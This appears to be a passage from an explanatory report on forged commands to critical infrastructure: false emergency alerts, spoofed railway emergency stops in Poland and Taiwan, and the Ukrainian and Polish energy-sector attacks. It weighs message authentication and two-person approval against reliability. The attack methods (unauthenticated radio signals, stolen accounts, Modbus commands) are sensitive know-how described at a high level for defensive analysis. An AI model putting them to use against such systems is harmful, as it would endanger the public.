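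The city gave few details of the attack because it feared a repeat. The City of Dallas' *City Manager update on outdoor warning siren system* (2017) describes how, as part of the follow-up, staff continued testing the system with tools that did not sound the sirens. Silent tests matter because residents could mistake a full test at an unexpected hour for a real warning.

In the summer of 2018, sirens in Genesee County, Michigan, sounded three times in about a month with no emergency. As in Maroochy, officials at first blamed a malfunction, but the third time, the tones led the head of the county's 911 service to suspect hacking, according to Michigan Public's *Hacking to blame for false emergency sirens in Flint* (2018). Officials can easily make this mistake when a siren cannot authenticate commands, because there is no record of a failed check to help them tell an attack from a fault.

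### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried an alert to take shelter at once from an incoming ballistic missile. The alert was false; a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had sent it during a drill.

The officer said afterwards that the threat had seemed real, and correctly remembered that the announcement starting the drill had included the words "This is not a drill". James Wiley, who presented the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, was cautious about this explanation because his colleagues had not been able to interview the officer. He said they could not fully judge whether the officer had believed a missile was coming or had meant to send only a test (MPR News, 2018).

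Either way, authentication would not have helped. The officer was entitled to send alerts and used the proper system, so a phone that checked the alert's origin would have found it genuine. Weaknesses in the agency's procedures made the mistake possible. Radio World reports that the agency's software used the same log-in for tests and live alerts, and that its confirmation prompt did not state that the message was about to go out to the public. One person could also send a missile alert without a colleague's approval.

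The agency then took too long to correct the error. US Pacific Command, the military headquarters responsible for telling the state about a real missile, quickly established that there was no threat, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. But the agency had no procedure for recalling an alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018* states that the agency took 13 minutes to announce the false alarm on social media and 38 to send a correction through the channels that had carried the alert.

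Hawaii now requires two qualified officers to validate an alert before it goes out, a form of the two-person control that also protects nuclear weapons, and a supervisor to oversee drills. Staff also have a prepared cancellation message they can send at once. The second officer helps only by checking the facts independently, because two people who have heard the same misleading announcement may make the same mistake. Waiting for a second approval also delays the warning if the missile is real. The cancellation needs as much protection as the alert, because a forged one could bring people out of shelter during an attack.

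Agencies elsewhere still raise false alarms themselves. In late November 2026, Washington State's emergency management agency took the blame for setting off tsunami sirens when there was no tsunami. People evacuated, according to Whatcom News' *WA Emergency Management Takes Blame for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026).

### Hijacked phone alerts in 2026

The best documented recent hijack took place in Brazil on the night of 19 June 2026, when phones in São Paulo, Brasília, Curitiba and other cities received false messages from the national civil defence system. *Телефоны орали даже в беззвучном режиме* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the messages used the "extreme alert" category, which made phones sound at full volume even in silent mode. One of about ten versions announced an alien attack, and contained spelling mistakes and a Portuguese word related to "misanthropy". According to the official estimate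 in ISTOÉ's *Alertas Falsos Defesa Civil* (2026), the messages reached 30 million people in seven states and the Federal District.

The attacker seems to have used stolen accounts rather than a forged radio signal. The government first traced the alerts to the southern state of Paraná, according to Brasil 247's *Governo identifica 10 alertas após possível invasão hacker* (2026). A day later, Sputnik Brasil's *Contas da Defesa Civil do Pará são usadas em disparos* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, named the civil defence agency of Pará, in the north, as the owner of the accounts. In either case, the alerts came through the official system from a recognised user, so nothing about them would have caused a phone to reject them. A rule like Hawaii's would have forced the attacker to steal a second officer's account.

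Officials took the platform offline at 1:30 a.m. When they reworked it a few days later, they restricted it to the national agency, working from the ministry's internal network, according to Bahia Notícias' *Governo do Brasil reformula sistema de alertas da Defesa Civil*. An outsider could then no longer use a stolen state password to send alerts. But while the restriction lasted, a state agency that saw a flood coming could not send its own warning through the system.

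The next large target was Ukraine's official Air Alert app, which sent 122 alerts in less than ten minutes late on Sunday 1 November, some of them warning of chemical or nuclear attack. The air force told the public within 15 minutes that someone had compromised the app. A few hours later, false messages appeared on the alert app of Russia's emergencies ministry. i24NEWS's *False Alert* (2026) suggests that the second attack was retaliation and that, given how fast the intruders acted, they already had access to the Russian system. Nobody has established who was responsible for either attack.

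### The next genuine alarm

The sewage in Maroochy and the overloaded phone lines in Dallas were direct effects, and they ended within days. A false public alarm can also do harm later if it leads people to ignore a real one. Radio World reports that Nicole McGinnis of the FCC warned a US Senate committee about this after the Hawaii alert. *Entenda ponto a ponto a suposta invasão no sistema nacional* (Moraes, 2026) reports that the security specialist José Milagre said the same about Brazil.

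Suppose a county's sirens sound for two real tornado warnings a year and at no other time. Residents can treat every alarm as real. Three false alarms, as in Genesee County, would cut the share of real ones to two in five. Going to the cellar would still be sensible, because it takes only a few minutes and a tornado can kill, but someone who has already got up for three false alarms may stay in bed.

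McGinnis and Milagre predicted how people would behave but offered no measurements. The nearest evidence comes from genuine alarms. According to i24NEWS, many Israelis began to ignore sirens for missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, between March and June 2025 because air defences almost always intercepted the missiles. Repeated alarms without visible harm therefore seem to weaken people's response, but it is unclear whether a single hijack, quickly corrected, has the same effect.

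## False emergency stops on railways in Poland and Taiwan

On many railways, a driver or signaller can stop every train in the area with one radio signal, for example when a car is stuck on a level crossing or two trains are approaching each other on the same track. The signal has to work within seconds, so older systems let any railway radio send it, with little or no check on the sender. Outsiders have therefore been able to stop trains that were in no danger, in Poland over several years and in Taiwan in April 2026.

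### The radio-stop in Poland

Polish trains carry an analogue radio with a function called radio-stop. When a driver or dispatcher triggers it, the radio transmits a fixed audio signal. Every train radio within range and on the same channel detects the signal and applies the emergency brake without waiting for the driver. A train at 120 km/h covers 33 metres a second, so saving a few seconds of reaction time can prevent a collision.

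The signal is the same every time and for every radio. It has no authentication tag, counter or expiry time, so the receiving radio can't verify who sent it or whether it is a recording. The analogue equipment had no practical way to compute a message authentication code (MAC). A common signal also meant that any train could stop any other, regardless of its owner or the age of its radio.

On the evening of Friday 25 August 2023, false radio-stop signals halted about 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Polish media reported that the sender also broadcast the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. More false stops followed that weekend near Gdynia and Białystok. Police in Białystok arrested two Polish men and seized radio equipment. PKP PLK, the state company that manages the tracks, restored traffic within hours and said passengers had not been in danger.

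Poland is the main land route for military aid to Ukraine, so many people suspected Russia. The anthem is weak evidence of Russian involvement, because a prankster could have played it as easily as a Russian agent. The signal carries only a few kilometres, so somebody had to be fairly near the tracks in each place.

False stops had also disturbed Polish railways before that summer. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, by Zubrzycka-Wasil, reports that unauthorised radio-stop signals between 2020 and 2023 were one reason Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined how the railways handled crises in those years. The paper does not give the number of signals, so it does not show whether August 2023 was exceptional.

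The auditors were more critical of the government than of the railway companies. In 2017 the companies had agreed on a joint crisis system under PKP PLK's leadership. Its members included PKP Telkol, which looks after railway radio and the radio-stop. The auditors found that the companies' procedures worked. But the infrastructure minister never joined the agreement and left railway risks out of the ministry's crisis plan, although the plan covered similar risks on the roads.

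The false signals near Szczecin stopped far fewer trains, and for less time, than a fault in the electronic signalling system did in March 2022. According to the audit, that fault led to the cancellation of 457 trains and delayed another 1,328, often by more than two hours.

Zubrzycka-Wasil also describes a Polish case that involved no radio signal. A maintenance company hired hackers to find out why trains it had serviced would not run, although they were in working order. The hackers found that the control software immobilised a train under certain conditions, such as standing for more than ten days at a competing repair workshop. They suspected the manufacturer, which has denied sabotage. Checking the sender of each radio message would not have helped, because the instruction was already in the train's software.

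### The move to digital radio

Poland is replacing its analogue railway radio with GSM-R, a railway version of 2G mobile telephony. Each GSM-R radio has a SIM card with a secret key, which the network uses to check the radio before letting it make calls. An emergency call then goes through the network to the trains in a defined area, so an outsider cannot stop trains using GSM-R just by playing the right sound on the right channel.

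In 2023 Poland planned to move almost all railway radio to GSM-R by 2025. This requires masts along the lines and a new radio in every cab. A line needs both systems until every locomotive on it has the new radio, and during that time a forged analogue signal can still stop every train set up to receive it. Most of the benefit therefore comes when the railway switches off the analogue stop function.

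SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) reports that railways across Europe have used GSM-R since 2000 and plan to replace it with a system based on 5G. Poland is still moving to GSM-R, which has a known security gap. As a second-generation network, it checks each radio's identity but does not prove its own, so an attacker with a false base station may be able to pose as the railway. This is much harder than copying an audio signal.

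### The General Alarm in Taiwan

Staff on Taiwan's high-speed line use handheld radios based on TETRA, the two-way radio standard that Midnight Blue had found to lack message authentication. Shan (2026) reports in *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail* that at 11:23 p.m. on Sunday 5 April 2026, during a holiday weekend, the operations control centre received an alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance department radio. It was a General Alarm, the highest-priority signal on the network.

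Early reports disagreed about what happened next. CPO Magazine wrote that staff received the signal and told trains to brake, while *Student Arrested in Taiwan for using SDR and Handheld Radios* described the alarm itself as an automatic instruction to drivers. According to the indictment, as summarised by 張 (2026) in *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年*, the control centre's radio switching computer automatically forwarded the alarm to drivers near its source, and the drivers applied the emergency brakes by hand.

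According to the indictment, three trains were in passenger service and a fourth was running empty, which explains why some reports mention three trains and others four. 三立新聞網's *好奇心害慘！23歲男大生「憑經驗」猜無線電ID…害高鐵急停 檢求刑2年*, for example, counts only the three with passengers.

According to 張, the four trains were delayed by a combined 48 minutes, an average of 12 minutes each, though several reports said that the trains stood still for 48 minutes. The disruption was small, but the line's trains run at up to 300 km/h, and emergency braking from high speed can throw standing passengers off their feet.

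Having a driver in the cab did not prevent the false stop, because a driver who receives a General Alarm has no time to investigate it and is right to brake first. In principle, a driver could have kept going if stopping had been plainly dangerous, for instance in a tunnel full of smoke.

### Finding the sender

The railway's staff first thought that an employee had set off the alarm, according to CPO Magazine. They counted their radios, found none missing and called the police. Over the next two weeks, investigators compared the network's logs with security camera footage. The logs recorded which base station had handled the alarm, so investigators knew which area to search. Investigators at Maroochy had no such records and had to capture the radio traffic themselves.

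Police identified a 23-year-old student as the suspect, and he was out on bail of NT$100,000 by the end of April. They said at first that he had worked out the network's settings by listening to the railway's radio traffic with a receiver connected to his laptop, and that a friend had supplied some of the settings. heise's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* notes that nobody knew whether he had used the weaknesses in TETRA's encryption that researchers published in 2023.

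The prosecutors describe a simpler method. According to 張, they say the 20-year-old friend gave the student a radio and the complete network settings, and that the student guessed the identity number of one of the railway's own radios from experience. If so, he did not need to break any encryption. Crystal Tu, a researcher quoted in Domino Theory's *Taiwan high speed rail breach reveals critical infrastructure vulnerabilities*, had also blamed the breach mainly on poor control of equipment and lax working practices.

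Prosecutors indicted the student on 7 October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026). They charged him under the Railway Act with endangering a core information system and asked for two years in prison. The friend is charged separately with helping him break in. The prosecutors say the student acted out of curiosity about radio technology. 三立新聞網's earlier *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善* said he had set off the alarm by accident. The indictment alleges that he sent it deliberately, but it gives only the prosecution's side.

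### The Railway Bureau's findings

Taiwan's Railway Bureau, the government regulator, published the results of a special inspection on 2 September. The inspection found shortcomings in how the company monitored its radio system, managed the radios' identification codes and kept custody of its equipment (李, 2026, *高鐵無線電遭盜接 鐵道局揪3缺失*). The line had run for almost 20 years without a known intrusion of this kind, which may be one reason nobody had tightened these routines.

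三立新聞網 reports that the company has since changed its radios' identity settings, added an encrypted identity check, and installed a system that detects radios registering in an unexpected place. The company plans to add more advanced verification later.

New identity numbers help only until somebody learns or guesses them, as the engineer at Maroochy found when he renumbered a pumping station. Location checks are more useful, because a maintenance radio appearing in a city flat late at night is a good reason to phone its owner. But these checks may miss an intruder standing beside a depot, and they can produce false alarms when staff work somewhere unusual.

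The identity check is the strongest of the three. The company added it only after the incident, which suggests that the network had previously accepted a radio by its number alone. When a radio has to prove its identity with a secret key, guessing a number is not enough. If the prosecutors are right about the student's method, the check would probably have stopped him, but it would not stop every forged alarm on a TETRA network.

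### Checking the radio but not the message

A TETRA network authenticates a radio by sending it a random challenge. The radio combines the challenge with its secret key and returns the result, and the network admits the radio if the result is right. Like an army patrol's challenge cards, this check does not protect what the radio sends afterwards.

In November 2026, Midnight Blue said of the Taiwanese incident that equipment makers, installers and owners commonly misunderstand what network authentication does, according to a summary in OffSeq's *A primer on TETRA mission-critical radio network authentication flaws* (2026). Network authentication does not show that an individual message came from the radio it names, or that the message arrived unaltered. A radio can also move from one base station to the next without authenticating again.

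Suppose that a maintenance worker's radio joins the network at 10 p.m. and passes the authentication check. At 11 p.m. a message arrives with that radio's number on it, and the network accepts it as coming from the same radio because of the earlier check. An attacker who can insert a message under that number therefore doesn't have to pass the check. If each message carried a message authentication code (MAC), the attacker would also need the worker's key.

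Inserting messages takes more skill than programming a radio with a guessed number, partly because the attacker has to get past the network's encryption. Critical Comms reports that Midnight Blue's method works whether or not the network authenticates its radios. Midnight Blue sees the greatest danger where TETRA carries data that controls equipment, or where false voice messages and alarms could disrupt airports, harbours, railways or sirens. OffSeq describes the Taiwanese stops as a mild example.

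A railway cannot easily fix this by itself. The TETRA standard itself lacks message authentication, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, so updating one manufacturer's radios would not solve the problem. An operator that sends its own control data over TETRA can put a MAC inside each message before passing it to the radio. An emergency alarm built into the radios is harder to protect this way, because the radio itself generates the signal and every other radio has to understand it.

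### The brake link on American freight trains

American freight trains have a radio link with a similar weakness. A freight train can be more than two kilometres long, and its brakes work by air pressure in a pipe that runs its whole length. When the driver lets air out at the front, the drop in pressure travels backwards, so the rear cars brake later. If something blocks the pipe, the cars behind the blockage may not brake at all.

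A device on the last car solves this problem by letting air out at the rear when the locomotive sends a radio command, so the brakes come on from both ends. In February 1996, a freight train with a blocked brake pipe ran away down Cajon Pass in California, and two of its crew died. Soon afterwards, US regulators required such two-way devices on many trains.

The emergency command for stopping a runaway train also works on a train that is running normally. CISA warned in a July 2025 advisory that the link did not properly authenticate its messages. Each message had only a checksum, a number computed from its contents that reveals transmission errors. Unlike a MAC, a checksum uses no secret key, so an attacker can compute a correct one for a forged message. According to the advisory, an attacker could make a train stop suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

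Neil Smith, one of the two researchers credited in the advisory, had first reported the problem in 2012. CISA said the industry had known of it for more than a decade, and that an attacker would need access to the tracks, specialised equipment and detailed knowledge of the protocol. Those conditions make a nationwide attack unlikely, but would not deter someone who wanted to stop a particular train.

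The Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, is working on a replacement, and Smith expected the first installations in 2027 at the earliest. As with other old protocols, the need for compatibility slows the change. Railways exchange locomotives and rear devices, so a new device has to work with whatever locomotive arrives.

Authentication should be easier to add here than to the Polish radio-stop, which has to work between trains that have had no earlier contact. The rear device needs to accept commands from only one locomotive at a time, and the crew already pairs the two before departure. The two could agree on a fresh secret key then.

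### Whether an emergency stop should need a key

The argument for accepting emergency stop signals without authentication is that a false stop usually delays trains by some minutes, while a missed one can kill people. Authentication keys can expire, and a technician may forget to install them after a repair. A locomotive from another company may have no keys that the local trains recognise. In any of these cases, a receiver that required authentication would reject the stop signal from a driver who had just seen a lorry on the tracks.

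The strength of this argument depends on how often the check fails. Suppose that a railway's staff send 200 genuine emergency stops a year and that one in 20 prevents a serious accident, for a total of ten accidents prevented a year. If the check wrongly blocks one genuine stop in 1,000, the railway can expect one extra accident in 100 years. If poorly managed keys cause it to block one in 50, the railway can expect one every five years. A national railway would find it hard to justify an extra serious accident every five years to avoid delays to a few dozen trains.

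The time needed to check a tag is a much weaker objection, because a train at 160 km/h travels less than a metre in the 21 milliseconds it takes to send Savchenko's extra fields.

An authentication check would not have to stop the public from raising an alarm either. Someone who sees a car stuck on a Polish level crossing has no railway radio, but can call the emergency number on the crossing's yellow sticker and give the location code printed there. The operator can then pass the warning to railway staff, who stop the trains. Only drivers, dispatchers and other railway staff need to send the signal directly, and a railway can give keys to all of them, including those visiting from other companies.

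An emergency stop that anyone can trigger can cause harm beyond delays. Hard braking can injure passengers and derail some long freight trains. A train may stop on a bridge or in a tunnel, where evacuation is difficult. Frequent false stops could also make staff slower to believe a real one, although the Polish radio-stop partly avoids this problem by braking trains automatically.

A train's radio could trigger the brakes at once if the stop signal has a valid authentication tag. If it doesn't, the radio could still warn the driver and slow the train to a speed at which it can stop within the distance the driver can see, rather than ignore the signal. The dispatcher would then confirm or cancel the emergency.

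| Rule for the train's radio | Genuine stop whose key check fails | Forged stop |
|---|---|---|
| Brake on every stop signal | Train stops | Train stops |
| Brake only if the tag is valid | Train continues at full speed | Train continues at full speed |
| Brake if the tag is valid, otherwise warn the driver and slow down | Train slows, and the driver can stop it | Train slows until the dispatcher cancels the stop |

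The compromise still lets an attacker slow traffic, and a train that only slows may hit an obstacle that emergency braking would have avoided. It suits a railway where keys seldom fail and drivers usually have a clear view ahead. It suits a high-speed line less well, because a driver cannot see nearly far enough to stop from 300 km/h and the train needs a long distance even to slow down.

The cancellation must always have a valid tag, because a forged one could send a train towards a real obstruction. Orders to proceed, release the brakes or raise a speed limit must have one for the same reason. Railways can be more lenient about stop orders, since a forged stop only holds up a train.

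### The night Germany's trains stopped

On 23 June 2026 Germany's GSM-R railway radio network failed at 10:30 p.m., and trains stopped across the country. There was no evidence of an attack. SC Media reports that engineers found and fixed the fault in about 90 minutes and that services were largely running again before 1 a.m. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway company, arranged accommodation for stranded passengers.

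The trains still worked, but they stopped because the railway could no longer run them safely without radio, which drivers and signallers need to warn each other of danger. Norway had a similar interruption on 8 October, when a fault in the phone company Telenor's mobile network cut off voice and emergency calls. Bane NOR, which manages the country's railway tracks, halted every train, according to FTRCRP's *Dead Air, Burning Racks, and a Record Fine* (2026).

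Stopping every train is a reasonable rule for a short failure late in the evening, but it lets a jammer stop trains without forging anything. Authentication would not have prevented the German or the Norwegian stoppage, and both delayed far more people than the false alarm in Taiwan.

If every train relied on a central computer to check the tags on emergency stops, a fault in that computer could disable emergency stops nationwide, and the railway would have to halt all its trains, as Germany did after its failure. A train that stores the keys it needs can check a tag by itself. It can also test its keys before each journey and report any fault, such as a missing key, to the crew before leaving the depot.

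## Attacks on power, heating and satellite modems in Ukraine

The intruders who attacked Ukraine's power, heating and satellite services came in through computer networks and could have been in another country, whereas the people who stopped trains in Poland and Taiwan had to be within radio range. The intruders entered the command channel at a different point in each attack, and the entry point largely determines whether authenticating every message would have stopped them.

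| Date | Target | Where the false commands entered | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | Three regional power companies | The operators' control software | Three to six hours |
| 17 December 2016 | Part of Kyiv's power supply | Malware that sent commands directly to substation equipment | About an hour |
| 24 February 2022 | Modems on the KA-SAT satellite network | The network's management system | Days for the network, months for some customers |
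| 22–23 January 2024 | Heating in Lviv | Commands sent from outside to heating controllers | Almost two days |

### Blackouts from the operators' own screens

The 2015 attack began in the spring, when office staff at Ukrainian electricity companies opened emailed Word and Excel attachments that installed a malicious program called BlackEnergy 3. The intruders apparently used it to steal passwords, then entered the control networks through remote-access links that seem to have required only a password. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, investigated the attack with SANS, a security training institute. Their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates that the intruders had been inside for more than six months before they cut the power.

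On the afternoon of 23 December the attackers took over operators' workstations at three regional companies and used the control software to open circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect power lines. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial control systems, reports that the attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and that several people operated the breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power. E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 affected substations across the three companies and suspect that the true figure is higher. It probably is, because one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, reported 30 by itself.

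The intruders also tried to keep the power off. They locked operators out of their workstations and erased computers. They overwrote the built-in software of the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers remotely even from an undamaged computer. They set backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

The companies switched to manual operation and sent crews to close the breakers. Kyivoblenergo's outage lasted about three hours, while The Washington Times (2016) reports a six-hour outage at another company, Prykarpattyaoblenergo. According to ICS-CERT, all three companies were still running under constraints two months later.

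Insurance Journal (2016) reports that Ukraine's security service blamed Russia and that the security firm iSight Partners blamed Sandworm, a Russian hacking group. The American investigators did not say who was responsible. They had interviewed staff at six organisations but could not examine the technical evidence themselves. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this attack and the one in Kyiv a year later.

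The intruders in the 2015 attack sent orders from stolen accounts, so message authentication would not have stopped them. A one-time code at login would have been more useful.

E-ISAC and SANS also expected that if companies restricted what each workstation could control, the attackers would bypass the control software and send commands directly to the equipment. They suggested authenticating those commands. They published this in March 2016, and an attack of this kind took place nine months later.

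### Industroyer in Kyiv

On 17 December 2016 part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. The cut removed roughly a fifth of the electricity the city was using at that time of night. ESET (2017), a Slovak security company, analysed a new piece of malware that it named Industroyer. It called Industroyer the main suspect and said it was "most probably" involved.

The 2015 intruders had to learn three different control systems and click through them, but Industroyer could operate switches and breakers without using the operators' screens. *Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017) describes four modules, each for one of the protocols that power companies use to control equipment or exchange data with it. A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages. With the right module, the malware could compose a correct "open" command and send it to a breaker's controller, which had no way to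 check where the command came from.

According to ESET, engineers designed these protocols decades ago with almost no security. An attacker can therefore reuse the modules at other substations that have the same protocols, after learning the addresses and layout of the equipment there.

Message authentication would have hindered Industroyer, but only if the malware could not use the key. If a power company installed a device that added an authentication tag to every command leaving the control network, malware on that network could send a false command through the device and get a valid tag for it. The company would do better with a device that tags a command only after an operator has approved it on the device's own screen. Attackers with malware elsewhere on the network would then have to deceive or impersonate an operator to get a tag.

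Security researchers made the attribution to Sandworm before the American charges. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists several reports that connect Industroyer with the group. One of them, from ESET in 2018, presented the first evidence linking Industroyer to NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at companies around the world in 2017.

### KA-SAT and the trusted management network

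Early on 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite internet modems across Europe went offline. They used KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat, and another company, Skylogic, ran the affected part of the network for Viasat. Customers included the Ukrainian military and other government agencies, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

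Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the intrusion to a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach the internal network from outside. The intruders moved from there to the part of the network from which engineers managed the modems. They then sent what Viasat calls "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect to the network.

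The security firm SentinelOne at first suspected that the attackers had tampered with the supply chain, for example by corrupting a software update. Viasat found no evidence of this but accepted SentinelOne's finding that the attackers had used a data-wiping program. Aerospace America notes that a Johns Hopkins University study and a researcher who examined one of the modems agree with Viasat about the VPN appliance.

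The EU's cybersecurity agency counted at least 27,000 affected devices. A factory reset could restore a modem, but Viasat often found it quicker to send a new one. It had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Thousands of customers were still offline in May. On 10 May the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formally attributed the attack to Russia, which denies carrying out such operations.

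The attack also left Enercon, a German manufacturer, unable to remotely monitor or control 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). CCDCOE places the turbines in Germany, but Enercon's statement, published by Evwind, refers to central Europe. The turbines kept generating power by regulating themselves in automatic mode. This was a good safe state for a short interruption, but reconnecting the turbines took weeks. Over 95 per cent were back online by 19 April, 54 days after the attack, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

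The false commands came from the system that was supposed to manage the modems, so authenticating every message would not have protected them. If Viasat had signed each command with a key stored in that system, the intruders could probably have used the key too. The modems needed a stricter rule for commands that could disable them than for routine changes.

### FrostyGoop and the heating in Lviv

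Late on 22 January 2024, intruders attacked Lvivteploenergo, the company that supplies heating and hot water in the western Ukrainian city of Lviv. The affected plant served more than 600 apartment buildings, according to Dragos, an American industrial security firm. Repairs took almost two days, during which residents endured sub-zero temperatures.

TechNadu's *January Cyberattack Shut Down Central Heating Systems in Ukraine's Lviv* reports that the intruders may have entered through a vulnerable internet-facing router that was poorly separated from the rest of the network. They sent commands to heating controllers over Modbus, a decades-old industrial protocol with no built-in authentication. The commands made the controllers report wrong measurements, so the heating system ran incorrectly.

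In April 2024 Dragos discovered the malware it calls FrostyGoop. Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* says that the Lviv intruders "likely" used it. Dragos concluded with moderate confidence that the malware had targeted controllers of the type installed in Lviv, because a configuration file associated with it contained the address of one.

Accounts of the damage differ. Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 "households" lost heating and that the company quickly restored it. Dragos' figure is 600 buildings, which better fits local media reports that the outage affected Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people. Six hundred households would fill only a few large apartment blocks. Trout's *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident* describes a related dispute over whether the attack was sophisticated and state-linked, as Dragos believes, or a smaller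 event.

The attribution is also the weakest of the four. *How Russia-Linked Malware Cut Heat to 600 Ukrainian Buildings in Deep Winter* (2024) reports that the connection led back to internet addresses in Moscow, but Dragos had not tied the intruders to any known group. An attacker can route a connection through another country, so the addresses alone do not identify the sender.

According to the same article, FrostyGoop appears to have run on the intruders' own computer. Antivirus software at the heating company could therefore not have found it, but a controller that required a valid tag on each command would have rejected FrostyGoop's commands unless the intruders had first found the key on one of the company's machines. Many industrial controllers cannot check tags, partly because of their age, but the company could have blocked access to its controllers from the internet without replacing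 them.

### The attack on Polish energy plants in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, as well as a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

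At the wind and solar farms, the intruders got in through remote-access devices that did not require a second login factor. Many of the controllers behind them still had their factory passwords. The intruders logged in and loaded corrupted firmware (the software built into a device), which made many controllers restart endlessly. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

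Tags on the grid operators' messages would not have helped, because the intruders were logged in to the controllers' own administration pages. A signature on the firmware might have helped. Newer versions of the most common controller could check such a signature before installing an update, but the owner had to switch the check on, and nobody had done so at the affected farms. Even with the check on, the intruders might have bypassed it through a flaw in the controller.

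At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to erase the company's computers. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the erasure on more than 100 machines. The erasing program used against the manufacturing company was different, and CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of it. One function contained nonsensical comments and overwrote files by a method that seems meant to save time but was slower than overwriting them completely.

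The intruders did more physical damage to operations at a smaller heat plant serving 50,000 residents. Its staff first blamed a contractor doing maintenance there. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that investigators spent more than three months reconstructing what happened.

The intruders had started from a wind farm with no direct connection to the plant. Both sites used a private mobile data network that a grid operator managed. The network let any connected device contact any other, and a controller at the heat plant still had its factory password. The intruders used this controller to enter the plant's network and spent about a week studying it. On the morning of 29 December they put other controllers into stop mode and set new passwords on them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

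Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers never lost heating. Authenticated commands might have prevented the shutdown if the controllers had accepted a stop order only from a machine with the right key, and if the intruders had not found that key during their week inside. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first known attack to reach industrial equipment through a private mobile network. It recommends treating such networks as untrusted and preventing devices on them from contacting one another.

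Polish politicians described the danger in stronger terms than the investigators did. The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026) quotes digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski as saying the country had come "very close to a blackout". CERT Polska concludes that even losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That figure is close to the number of customers the large plant heats, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes the threat as a loss of heating.

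The experts disagreed about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of the group Static Tundra. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid*, Dragos attributed the attack with medium confidence to Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. In July 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Holyrood lists Static Tundra as another name for Centre 16, so this attribution agrees with CERT Polska's.

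The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant. The same people were probably responsible, because the attackers came in through one of the wind farms attacked that day and disabled some of the equipment in the same way.

### Separate approval for dangerous commands

A power company can require an operator to confirm each command to open a breaker, as E-ISAC and SANS suggest. But if the confirmation prompt appears on the same screen as the command, an intruder who controls the workstation can click "yes". The confirmation has to come through a separate channel, for example from a colleague on another device.

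For satellite modems, the owner could keep two signing keys in separate places and require both signatures before a modem overwrites the data it needs to connect. Engineers would seldom need to send such a command, so an hour's delay would do little harm. A power company has less time, because its operators may have to disconnect whole districts within minutes to prevent a wider blackout.

As a compromise, a company could let an operator open a few breakers alone but require a second person for more. If the limit were three breakers in ten minutes, an intruder at one workstation could open 18 in an hour, and the company would probably notice the first outages well before then. In a real emergency, the second person would have to be available immediately, even at night. The substations or a separate computer would have to enforce the limit, because an intruder could remove a limit set on the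 workstation.

E-ISAC and SANS also recommend giving each workstation control over only part of the grid, so that an operator responsible for the eastern breakers could not open the western ones. The 2015 intruders had months to find more workstations and passwords, so this would have slowed them down but might not have stopped them. Such restrictions would also limit the damage an AI agent with access to the control software could do.

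### Limits in the equipment

Fixed limits, like the 40% cap on valve V-12, would also have helped in some of these attacks. A heating controller could keep the water above a minimum temperature whenever it was freezing outside. But the controllers in the Lviv attack reported wrong measurements, so the limit would need its own thermostat, with settings that nobody could change over the network.

The smaller Polish heat plant could have set its controllers to accept a remote stop command only after someone on site turned a physical key, which a remote intruder could not have done. The same rule would delay a legitimate engineer who needed to stop the turbine from home, so the plant would also need a staffed emergency stop on site.

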